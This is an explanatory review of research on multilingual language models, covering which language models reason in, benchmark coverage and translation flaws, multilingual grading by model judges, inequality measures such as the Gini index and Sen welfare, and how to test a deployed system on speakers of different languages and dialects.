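Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured how making a model reason in a given language affects its accuracy. When they instructed a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to reason in a particular language, it did so only 46% of the time on competition mathematics. When they also began its reasoning with a sentence in that language, the figure rose to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Smaller versions lost accuracy even on the grade-school problems.

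Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, also found that English reasoning was usually more accurate than reasoning in the language of the question. The advantage of English was larger for low-resource languages and expert-level science questions.

Part of the advantage may come from how well a model uses English text rather than how well it reasons. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave a model traces it had written in Swahili or Telugu, along with questions in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher when they first translated the traces into English.

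Reasoning in English can also introduce errors, because the model has to translate the question. On grade-school mathematics, Saji and colleagues attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to translation mistakes, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the errors. They also cover only errors made when reasoning in English, which was still more accurate overall.

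Forcing a model to reason in a language it rarely reasons in may exaggerate the cost. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, made a fairer comparison by training two versions of a model with 3.35 billion weights. Both had the same base and the same training examples, but one learned to reason only in English and the other in the language of the question. The table gives average scores out of 100 in languages other than English:

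| Task | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Following detailed instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| Practical knowledge from local cultures | 72.3 | 70.7 |
| Reasoning about local cultures | 42.6 | 39.8 |

On grade-school mathematics, the loss was also at most about 3 points. The loss is therefore small for most tasks, but on advanced mathematics the second model's number of correct answers fell by two-fifths. In return, it reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time on every test.

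The model needed fewer than 5,000 translated reasoning examples for each of most of the 44 languages other than English. It also learned to reason in languages for which it had seen only ordinary requests and answers. In a separate experiment, training on more languages strengthened this transfer without lowering accuracy, so the curse of multilinguality did not appear.

Forcing Qwen3.5-4B to reason in the user's language worked much worse than training it to do so. When Mofakhami and colleagues started the model's reasoning traces in that language, its score fell by about 12 points on both advanced mathematics and open-ended writing, and many of the traces got stuck repeating the same text.

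Neither the last two rows of the table nor the results in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) support the idea that reasoning in the local language helps with questions about the local culture. Some researchers expect it to help because pretraining text in that language contains more of the relevant knowledge. Jinnai trained a model to reason only in Japanese, and its score fell from 88.3% to 86.7% on questions about everyday morality in Japan and from 97.9% to 85.8% on a test of cultural bias. Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics and code weakened the model's social judgement, so the choice of language may not have caused the drop.

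Jinnai's model did about as well as English-reasoning models on most English tests but worse on some Japanese ones. It also depended on earlier pretraining in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps with the same method, only 3.1% of the original Qwen-3-8B's reasoning traces contained Japanese, while the version with extra Japanese pretraining reached 100% within a few hundred steps. Speakers of a language with too little text for such pretraining may therefore have to rely on transfer from other languages.

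### Training methods that choose the language

Both Jinnai and the developers of the next method used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program gives each one a reward $r_k$. It then calculates

$$A_k = \frac{r_k-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely.

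If every answer to a question gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. This happened in more than half of Jinnai's training batches until the model had been trained on some worked examples in Japanese. The same problem arises in any language where the model fails every attempt, so this kind of training can favour languages that the model already handles fairly well.

One solution is to let the model try a question in several languages. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, generate some answers in the language of the question and others in languages chosen by a router. For a question on topic $t$ about region $g$, the router picks language $\ell$ with probability

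$$p(\ell) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{a_{t,\ell}+b_{g,\ell}}{\tau}\right).$$

The scores $a$ and $b$ rise for languages whose answers have earned high rewards on that topic or region, and a higher $\tau$ makes the choice more random. An answer's reward depends on how close its meaning is to that of a reference answer, and an answer in the wrong language gets zero. The similarity measure scores some pairs of languages higher than others, so the researchers correct for this before comparing answers. Without that correction, the router could favour a language just because the measure gives it higher scores.

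The gains over ordinary GRPO varied by model. Across five benchmarks, the average score rose from 30.42 to 32.15 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 22.18 to 22.29 for Llama 3.2 1B. Most of Qwen's gain came from mathematics. Its average rose from 35.09 to 37.94 in the languages used in training but fell from 19.44 to 19.08 in the others.

*ExpLang* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning traces by letting the model choose which language to reason in during training. This improved accuracy more than English-only training on the same computing budget, and the traces were shorter.

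A model that chooses its own reasoning language may pick one the user can't read, so *ExpLang* also lets people set the language with a tag. Its tests of this feature count an answer as wrong if the model reasoned in a language other than the one requested. Otherwise, a model told to reason in Thai would get credit for correct answers it reached by reasoning in English.

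## Choosing the tests and measuring the gap

Developers keep whichever version of a system scores best on their benchmarks, so any improvement in abilities they don't measure is accidental. If none of the benchmarks is in Thai or Bengali, for example, developers won't notice when a filter deletes Thai text or a tuning method makes the system worse at Bengali.

Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, describe a standard experiment, which they call "square one", in which researchers train a common type of model on English data and try to raise its accuracy. They classified 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference. Of these papers, 69.4% tested only on English, and 38.8% measured only accuracy or F1.

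Researchers who go beyond square one usually address only one further concern at a time. Ruder and colleagues checked conference papers for contributions to four areas: multiple languages, fairness, efficiency and interpretability (the study of why a model gives a particular output). More than half of the papers contributed to none of these, and only 6.1% contributed to two or more, nearly always including efficiency. Fewer than 1% combined any two of the other three. Five of the six papers in the ethics track used only English. Unequal service across languages involves both fairness and multiple languages, so hardly any of the papers addressed it.

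Testing only in English can also mislead researchers. One algorithm was meant to work out sentence structure without labelled examples, but its design favoured structures that branch to the right, as English sentences mostly do. It therefore did better in English than in languages with other structures, so English results alone would have overstated its ability.

These counts are from 2021, before chatbots changed much of the field. At the time, academic rewards did little to encourage wider testing. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) found in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* that the number of languages in a paper did not predict how often researchers cited it. The economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers on that language better than the number of speakers did.

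### Which languages developers report

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the documents that came with 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Developers reported no multilingual tests for eight of the releases. They listed the tested languages for 11 of the 15 models with public weights but only one of the eight closed models. They reported safety tests in languages other than English for only four of the 23 releases.

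Developers who reported multilingual results rarely chose the same tests. Each of the three most common benchmarks appeared in only four releases, so readers can seldom compare two models in the same language. Developers almost never used benchmarks that speakers had written in their own languages, such as those for African languages.

Some newer documents include more about multilingual testing. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual work among the areas tested. According to a comment in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*, the company's June card for Claude Mythos 5 gives results on three multilingual benchmarks: Global MMLU, INCLUDE and MILU, which covers Indian languages. All three are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so they show little about how well a model writes in a language.

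The comment gives one figure per test. For Global MMLU, which exists in 42 languages, the figure is 93.2%. A model would get that average if it scored 95% in 38 languages and 76% in the other four. Speakers of those four languages would need the separate scores to see that the model did worse in their language.

High scores on such tests may also reflect better reasoning more than better command of a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) makes this case by comparing how benchmarks and users rank three open models, each in a version that reasons before answering and one that does not. The user rankings came from votes on LMArena, a website where people choose between models' answers. The two sets of rankings differed most on the two versions of the same model. The reasoning versions did far better on INCLUDE and on translated competition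 mathematics, but had no matching advantage in users' votes.

### What the benchmarks cover

A developer who wants to test more widely has many benchmarks to choose from, but most offer few tests outside the largest languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues also examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The ten languages with the most resources had tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically had tests for one to three, mainly translation and the classification of short texts. The languages with the least data had almost no tests of safety, programming or following instructions.

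Many languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check a result for them against a second test. The study gives their share as 36% but their number as 48 out of 219, which would be 22%. The collection includes only two languages from Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400.

If each language in each dataset counts as one test, 56% of the tests were translations from English, 36% were written in the language itself, and the rest were partly adapted. Translation is popular because one set of questions can serve dozens of languages and identical questions make scores easier to compare. A benchmark that speakers write from scratch is usually a better test of their language, but it takes more work and covers fewer languages.

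### Questions about America in other languages

MMLU, a widely used English benchmark, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Developers often use translations of it to test models in other languages. A model can then get a question wrong in Hindi because it lacks knowledge of American law, even if its Hindi is good.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how many test questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people labelled each of 2,850 questions, and by majority vote 28% required such knowledge. Of the questions that depended on a region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of the questions tied to Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. One subject, on moral judgements, requires the model to apply American standards.

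The researchers drew 50 questions from every subject regardless of its size, so the share in the full test could differ from 28%. Such questions can be legitimate, since a student in Delhi may well ask about American history, but the test contains too few questions about Indian history and other topics that people in Delhi are more likely to ask about.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on all the annotated questions, and separately on the culture-specific and culture-neutral ones. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culture-specific questions and 3.4 on the culture-neutral ones. Most moved by one or two places, though a few moved by four.

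Part of that contrast comes from the sizes of the two sets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The culture-specific set is less than half the size of the neutral one, which makes its rankings less stable. The result is still a good reason to report the two sets separately, but it doesn't establish that cultural content caused all the extra movement in the rankings. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date.

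A low score on culture-specific questions is also hard to interpret. Models scored higher on these questions than on the neutral ones, because most of the culture-specific questions come from the humanities and social sciences, while the neutral set has more science and medicine. In a smaller version of the benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, models did worse on the culture-specific questions. Developers should therefore compare the two sets within the same subjects.

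### Errors in translation

Translation can also damage a question. For *Global MMLU*, professional translators checked Google's translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and changed 38.5% of the questions they reviewed. Some of these changes only made the text more fluent, so fewer than 38.5% contained errors. But all four languages are widely spoken, and machine translation works comparatively well for them.

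Translation errors make a model look worse than it is when they leave a question with no right answer, but they can also make it look better. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored clearly higher on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, whereas in French the human translations generally gave higher scores. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text, which would make machine-translated questions easier for them. They showed this comparison for only three languages. If the Yoruba pattern holds more widely, machine-translated benchmarks understate the gap for the languages where it is largest.

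Another risk with translated questions is that models may have seen the English originals in training. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven small and medium-sized models. They wrote nine paraphrases of each question and checked whether a model did significantly better on the original wording, which would suggest that it had memorised the question. On MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems from 2022, they found a significant difference in 45.5% of model-language pairs. On Global MMLU the figure was 1.7%, which is not evidence of memorisation, since chance alone could produce about 5%.

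This method is weaker for small languages because another language model writes the paraphrases and may write them badly. A low figure for such a language could mean either that the models had not seen the test or that the check failed. A model can also do better with one wording than another for reasons other than memorisation.

### When the wording decides the score

Many multiple-choice tests of pretrained models do not ask for an answer. The testing program calculates how probable the model finds the text of each option $a_i$ after the question $q$, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice:

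$$\hat y = \arg\max_i \log P(a_i \mid q).$$

This makes the result depend on how the test writer phrased the options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Portuguese word for "bus", which is "ônibus" in Brazil and "autocarro" in Portugal. A model trained mostly on Brazilian text may reject a correct answer containing "autocarro".

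To measure the effect, they trained one model on 120 billion tokens of English and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. They gave each language its own tokenizer, with almost the same number of characters per token, so that neither model saw less content. Although the two models should have known much the same things, the English model scored higher on MMLU, by 2.7 points with 1 billion weights, 3.8 with 3 billion and 3.4 with 8 billion.

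Their remedy, ParaEval, gives each option several wordings. A language model writes up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and the program uses the most probable version of each:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_i \max_j \log P(a_i^{(j)} \mid q).$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.03, so ordinary scoring marks the model wrong. If the best paraphrases raise these to 0.06 and 0.04, ParaEval marks the model right. The wrong options need paraphrases too, because paraphrasing only the right answers would raise every model's score.

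With ParaEval, the gap on MMLU fell to about half a point at all three sizes. Janeiro and colleagues also compared two English models, one trained on the original text and one on text translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the first model scored 4.4 points higher under ordinary scoring. With ParaEval, the second model led by 1.3 points.

Some of the gap between English and Spanish remained on questions where the models had to write the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, accepting more versions of each answer cut the gap from 8.9 to 6.6 points for the middle-sized models. The researchers think their lists of acceptable answers were still incomplete. The Spanish model may also have learned a little less, because translation loses some information.

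The experiment is strong evidence that a gap of two to four points between languages can come from the test alone. It is weaker evidence about larger gaps, or about languages further from English than Spanish is. The result matters most for pretrained models, since a chatbot that replies with an option's letter doesn't have to assign a high probability to the option's wording. But the researchers found similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion weights when they scored those models in the same way.

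### Language models as judges

Developers often use another language model to grade free-form answers. If that model grades less reliably in some languages, the measured gap will reflect its grading errors as well as the weaknesses of the model being tested.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies of such judges. In one, researchers gave five models the same content in different languages and checked whether each model's verdicts stayed the same. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

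$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The average was about 0.3. If there were two equally likely verdicts, that would mean agreement in 65% of cases, when guessing would give 50%.

The judges in that study included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and current models may be more consistent. But the review also covers work in which model judges agreed very little with human judges in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and one case where researchers used a model judge in several languages without checking it against human judgments in any of them.

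A better prompt does not always solve the problem. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers need to check both the judge and its prompt in each language before relying on the results. As with model annotators, this means having speakers of each language grade a sample of the same answers, which would show whether the judge is systematically harsher in one language. Without this check, a developer who sees lower grades in Bengali can't tell whether to improve the model or replace the judge.

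### Measures of inequality

Once a developer has trustworthy scores, there are several ways to summarise them. Let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be a system's scores in $K$ languages and $\bar s$ their mean. The simplest measures of inequality are the gap and the worst-group score:

$$\text{gap} = \max_k s_k - \min_k s_k, \qquad \text{worst} = \min_k s_k.$$

Both depend on one or two languages and ignore the rest. The Gini index, the same measure as the Gini coefficient used earlier for token counts, takes every pair of languages into account:

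$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |s_i-s_j|}{2K^2\,\bar s}.$$

The Gini index divides by the mean, so it measures relative differences between scores, not how high the scores are. A system that scores 20 in every language and one that scores 90 in every language both have a Gini index of 0.

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, warn that a low Gini index can also hide a wide gap. On knowledge tests, the most equal of their seven models had an index of only 0.064, but the gap between its best and worst languages still averaged 36% of the mean.

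Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, combines the level of the scores with their equality:

$$W = \bar s\,(1-G).$$

$W$ is the average score of the worse-served of two languages picked at random, where the same language can be picked twice. Raising any language's score therefore raises $W$, and raising a low score has a larger effect than raising a high one. The gap and the Gini index do not have this property, since lowering the scores of the best-served languages improves both.

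All these measures give each language the same weight, whether it has a million speakers or a billion. Blasi and colleagues let the weights vary. They first turn each score into a utility $u_k$ by dividing it by the highest possible score. They then calculate

$$M_\tau = \sum_k d_k u_k, \qquad d_k = \frac{n_k^{\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{\tau}},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of people who speak language $k$. This $\tau$ is a different quantity from the sampling temperature. At $\tau=1$ every speaker counts equally, at $\tau=0$ every language does, and values in between are compromises.

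The choice of $\tau$ changes which languages deserve attention first. Bringing language $k$ up to a perfect score would add $d_k(1-u_k)$ to the total. With the systems of 2021, weighting languages by their number of speakers gave priority to very large ones such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, even though those systems served them fairly well. Intermediate values of $\tau$ favoured languages that were both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba and Kurdish. Weighting all languages equally favoured very small ones, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

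The same formula works for varieties of one language. For question answering in Swahili, Blasi and colleagues found about 10% less utility for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

The formula uses a score as a rough approximation of usefulness. When a task has no highest possible score, Blasi and colleagues divide by the score of the best-served language. An improvement in that language alone therefore lowers the calculated utility of all the others, although their speakers are no worse off.

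### One comparison, several winners

In an invented example, a developer has to choose between two systems for five languages, which have 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the speakers. System A scores 90, 85, 80, 50 and 45 in these languages, in the same order. System B scores 60 in each.

The absolute differences between A's scores, summed over all 25 ordered pairs of languages, come to 500. A's Gini index is therefore $500/(2\times 25\times 70)$, or about 0.143, and its Sen welfare is $70\times(1-0.143)=60$.

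| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over languages | 70 | 60 | A |
| Mean over speakers | 81.25 | 60 | A |
| Worst language | 45 | 60 | B |
| Gap | 45 | 0 | B |
| Gini index | 0.143 | 0 | B |
| Sen welfare | 60 | 60 | Tie |

Weighting by speakers helps A here because A scores best in the largest languages. If the order of the shares were reversed, so that half of the speakers used the language in which A scores 45, A's mean over speakers would be 57.5 and B would score higher.

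The same choice can arise with real models. On the reasoning tests in *DEPART*, Aya Expanse 32B had a higher mean than Sarvam 105B (67.7 against 64.8), but their Sen welfare was almost identical (59.8 and 59.9). Across all the tests, Aya did better in the best-resourced languages (80.8 against 74.7) and Sarvam did better in the least-resourced ones (51.4 against 47.3).

An average over several tests can mislead in the same way as an average over languages. In that study, which model did best on reasoning depended heavily on the test. The interaction between model and test accounted for 46.3% of the variation in reasoning scores, while overall differences between models accounted for only 12.7%. A developer could therefore change which model ranks first by dropping one test, even if the weight given to each language stayed the same.

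Short tests also exaggerate inequality. Suppose system B's true score is 60 in all five languages, and the developer tests each with a different set of 100 questions. Each measured score will typically be off by about 5 points, and the best and worst will on average be about 11 points apart. With 400 questions per language, this false gap shrinks to about 6 points. Anyone who reports a gap or a worst-language score should also report the margin of error.

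### Whom to serve

Whether A or B is better depends on whom the system should serve, which calculation alone cannot decide. Each measure reflects a different view of this, and a developer who reports only the mean has also chosen one, perhaps without noticing.

The argument for counting speakers is that people matter equally, whatever language they use. System A serves 85% of speakers much better, and it would be strange to deny them that because the other 15% can't have it too. Many speakers of small languages can also switch to a larger language they know. But switching is hardest for those with the least schooling, and counting speakers will rarely give a developer reason to work on a language with 50,000 speakers.

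Counting languages equally makes more sense to people who think languages are worth supporting for their own sake. A community may want its children to use technology without giving up the language they speak at home. The drawback is that one person's needs can count thousands of times as much as another's because fewer people speak the first person's language.

Choosing the system that scores highest on its worst language follows the same reasoning as worst-group training. *DEPART* traces the use of this rule for selecting multilingual models to Choudhury and Deshpande, who argued for it in 2021. The rule suits services that people cannot replace or refuse, such as an emergency line or an application for public benefits, where a government owes every citizen a usable system. It is less suitable for a product with many alternatives, and if applied strictly, it lets one very difficult language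 determine the choice for everyone.

Sen welfare is attractive to developers who care about both the average and the worst-off. In the example, a one-point gain in A's worst language raises Sen welfare by 0.36, while the same gain in its best language raises it by 0.04. This nine-to-one ratio follows from the formula and the number of languages, neither of which makes it the right ratio, so a developer who adopts it should be willing to defend it.

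The gap and the Gini index are useful for detecting that some groups get worse service and for tracking the difference over time. They are poor rules for choosing a system, because a system can score better on both by serving the best-served groups worse, without improving service for anyone.

The quality users need may matter more than any of these formulas. If a system is useful at a score of 55 or above, A serves 85% of the speakers and B serves all of them, but if the task requires 70, A still serves 85% and B serves nobody. A developer can find that threshold only by studying what people do with the system, and it may be much higher for medical advice than for drafting a letter.

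Publishing the score for every language, along with the number of test questions used, lets readers apply whichever measure they think is right. This takes almost no extra work once the tests are done. Someone choosing a system for a clinic in Lagos could then look up the score for Yoruba instead of relying on a developer's view of how much Yoruba should count.

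## Checking a finished system on different users

A published score for Yoruba is of little use to a clinic in Lagos whose patients write in Nigerian Pidgin or in English they learned at school. The clinic can run its own check, because anyone who can send requests to a system can test it on different users.

### How to run the check

A fair check keeps the task and content the same and changes only the user. Logs of real conversations rarely allow this, since people in different groups ask about different things, some of them harder. A tester can instead translate a set of questions, rewrite them in another dialect, or show the same content to people from each group and have them ask in their own words. Having people write the requests costs the most, but it captures differences in phrasing that a translator or rewriting program would miss.

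Using the same questions for every group also makes the result more precise. Suppose a system answers 940 of 1,000 questions correctly in English and 920 of 1,000 in Yoruba. If the two sets contained different questions, the 95% margin of error on the two-point gap would be about 2.2 points, so chance could explain it. With the same $n$ questions in both languages, the tester can count the $b$ questions that the system got right only in English and the $c$ that it got right only in Yoruba. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its margin of error is roughly

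$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

If $b$ is 50 and $c$ is 30, the margin shrinks to about 1.7 points, and the gap is probably real.

When people write the requests, the number of people matters too, because requests from one person tend to succeed or fail together. If each person writes $m$ requests, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person, then $N$ requests carry about as much information as

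$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Running the model several times on each request reduces the noise from its random choice of words, but can't make up for having too few people.

Testers should use the version and settings that users will get, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. A model that picks the right option but explains it in French needs a different fix from one that picks the wrong option.

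### Languages: results up to 2025

Early chatbots performed poorly in many African languages. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports scores on about 500 translated questions per language. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. The later GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic. Amharic had gained far more than English but was still 51 points behind. Gains between the two models also varied among the African languages, with Hausa rising from 26.1% to 58.5% and Northern Sotho only from 26.9% to 37.4%.

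Takase and Honda tested four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on MGSM, the set of translated school mathematics problems. They gave each model six worked examples before each question. This is a selection of the scores:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
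| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.2 | 86.4 | 64.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 92.4 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 88.8 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

The gap between English and Swahili fell from 30.4 points in Qwen2.5 to 21.2 in Qwen3, and the gap with Telugu fell from 29.2 to 11.6. Qwen3's Swahili gap is still large. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so Qwen3 made 11 mistakes in English and 64 in Swahili. The margin of error on that gap is only about 6 points, even without accounting for the fact that both languages use the same questions.

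Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had almost the same average score over the 11 languages tested (85.6 and 85.7), but Gemma 3 scored 10 points higher in Swahili. A Kenyan school that compared only the averages would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

Some of the other gaps are suspicious. Both models did better in Thai and Telugu than in Japanese, and Gemma did better in Swahili than in French, although French has far more text online. The amount of training text therefore can't explain the whole pattern. Faulty translations of the French and Japanese problems, or a scoring program that misreads some answers, could produce these gaps. Before trying to improve a model's French, a developer should have a French speaker read the questions it got wrong.

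### Languages: the newest models

On some tests the gaps have nearly closed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global MMLU for four current Claude models in 15 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four and Haiku 5.5 the smallest:

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
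| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2 scored at least 98.5% of its English result in every language listed. The gap with English grows as the models get smaller, and fastest in Yoruba. A business that moves its chatbot from Fable to Haiku to save money would lose little quality for Spanish-speaking customers and much more for Yoruba-speaking ones.

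Percentages of the English score make the difference look smaller than it may feel to a user. If Haiku got 90% of the questions right in English, 87% of that would be 78.3%, and mistakes would rise from 10% to 21.7%. If Fable got 94% in English, its mistakes would rise from 6% to about 7.4% in Yoruba. (The English scores here are invented, because the table doesn't give them.)

Anthropic also left out questions that safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. In the worst case, with no exclusions in English and 1.7% in Yoruba, counting the missing answers as wrong would lower Fable's Yoruba score from 98.5% to about 96.8%, doubling the gap with English. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting. Users on a faster or cheaper setting may see a wider gap, and a tester would have to repeat the check on that setting to find out.

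The published scores leave out many of Global MMLU's languages, including Igbo and Chichewa, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a model writes. Anthropic states in its June card for Claude Mythos 5 that "output quality varies by language". It reports an average of 90.5% on INCLUDE, whose questions come from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages, and 92.9% on MILU.

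According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, OpenAI tested GPT-5, its 2025 model, on a version of the MMLU benchmark that professional translators had put into a range of languages. The reasoning version did slightly better than the earlier o3 model in eight languages, all Asian or African, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. It did slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and about the same in Brazilian Portuguese. The version without extended reasoning did slightly worse than o3 in every language tested. If these small differences are real, the gap between languages narrowed partly because scores fell slightly in the languages that had been ahead.

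*Afri-MCQA* (2026), which introduces a test about African cultures that uses pictures as well as text, also reviews earlier text-only benchmarks in African languages. It reports that models did consistently poorly on them, with open-weight models well behind proprietary ones. Those benchmarks predate the models in the table above, but the difference still matters to a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company and has to run a model on its own computers.

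### English in 927 places

A system can also serve speakers of the same language unequally. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) measured how well models predict English from different parts of the world. They gathered tweets posted within 25 kilometres of 927 airports and sorted them into small collections, each from one place. To keep the subject matter similar, they included in every collection one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, such as "money", "family" and "school". This gave 86,186 collections from 130 countries, averaging about 3,900 words each.

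The researchers then calculated the perplexity of each collection for six models from two series, OPT and BLOOM. To compare models, they converted each perplexity $x$ to

$$z = \frac{x-\bar x}{s},$$

where $\bar x$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's perplexities over all the collections. A negative value means that the model predicts a place's English better than average.

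The OPT and BLOOM models predicted English from the United States and Britain best, and most of the cities where they did worst were in India and Southeast Asia. Although OPT's training data was in English alone and BLOOM's covered 46 languages, mostly the same places were hard for both series, with correlations in the upper 0.80s for all but the smallest BLOOM model. Making the models larger hardly changed the pattern, though the largest had only 3 billion weights.

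National averages hid variation between places within each country, with a standard deviation of 0.19 in Britain, 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia. A tester who samples only Delhi and Mumbai could therefore get a misleading result for India as a whole.

Perplexity only indirectly measures how well a model serves its users. A tweet with standard grammar and vocabulary may be hard to predict because it mentions a local politician, and a model can correctly process a sentence that it would not have predicted. Where someone tweets is also an imperfect guide to how they speak. The models predicted English from Mongolia better than English from Australia, perhaps because many people who tweet in English from Mongolia are visitors.

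OPT and BLOOM date from 2022, so these results describe older models. More recent dialect tests, such as those by Ryan and colleagues, Mire and colleagues and *The Dialect Tax*, examined tuning or reward models, so they don't show how large the gap is in a current chatbot. A company that serves Indian customers would learn more by asking a few dozen of them to write typical requests.

### Native and non-native writers

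Reusens and colleagues ran this kind of check with native and non-native English speakers. They took 100 examples from each of ten datasets, covering tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, rating reviews, paraphrasing sentences and writing articles from a title or summary. Participants saw a task and the answer a model should give, then wrote the prompt themselves, so writers with different backgrounds were trying to get the same answer.

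The researchers read every prompt and removed those that gave away the answer, ignored the required format or showed that the writer had misunderstood the task. They kept 12,519 prompts by 124 people and ran them on five chat models, all now out of date. The next table gives accuracy on the classification tasks. The objective tasks had one correct answer, and the only subjective task was to work out how many stars a food review was meant to give. In the two columns headed "told", the instructions also correctly described the writer as a native or non-native speaker.

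| Model | Objective, native | Objective, non-native | Told, native | Told, non-native | Subjective, native | Subjective, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

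When the models had no information about the writer, the gaps between native and non-native writers on the objective tasks were at most about a percentage point. The gaps were statistically significant for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen, though Sonnet's disappears when the scores are rounded to two decimal places. GPT-4o made about seven mistakes per 100 prompts for non-native writers and six for native ones. It made about five for people who learned English from native speakers in countries such as the United States and Britain, and seven for everyone else.

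The ranges that Reusens and colleagues reported with these averages cover only the variation between three runs of each model, not how much the result depends on who took part. Each participant wrote about 101 prompts on average. Even if results from the same person had a correlation of only 0.02, the 12,519 prompts would provide about as much information as 4,200 independent ones.

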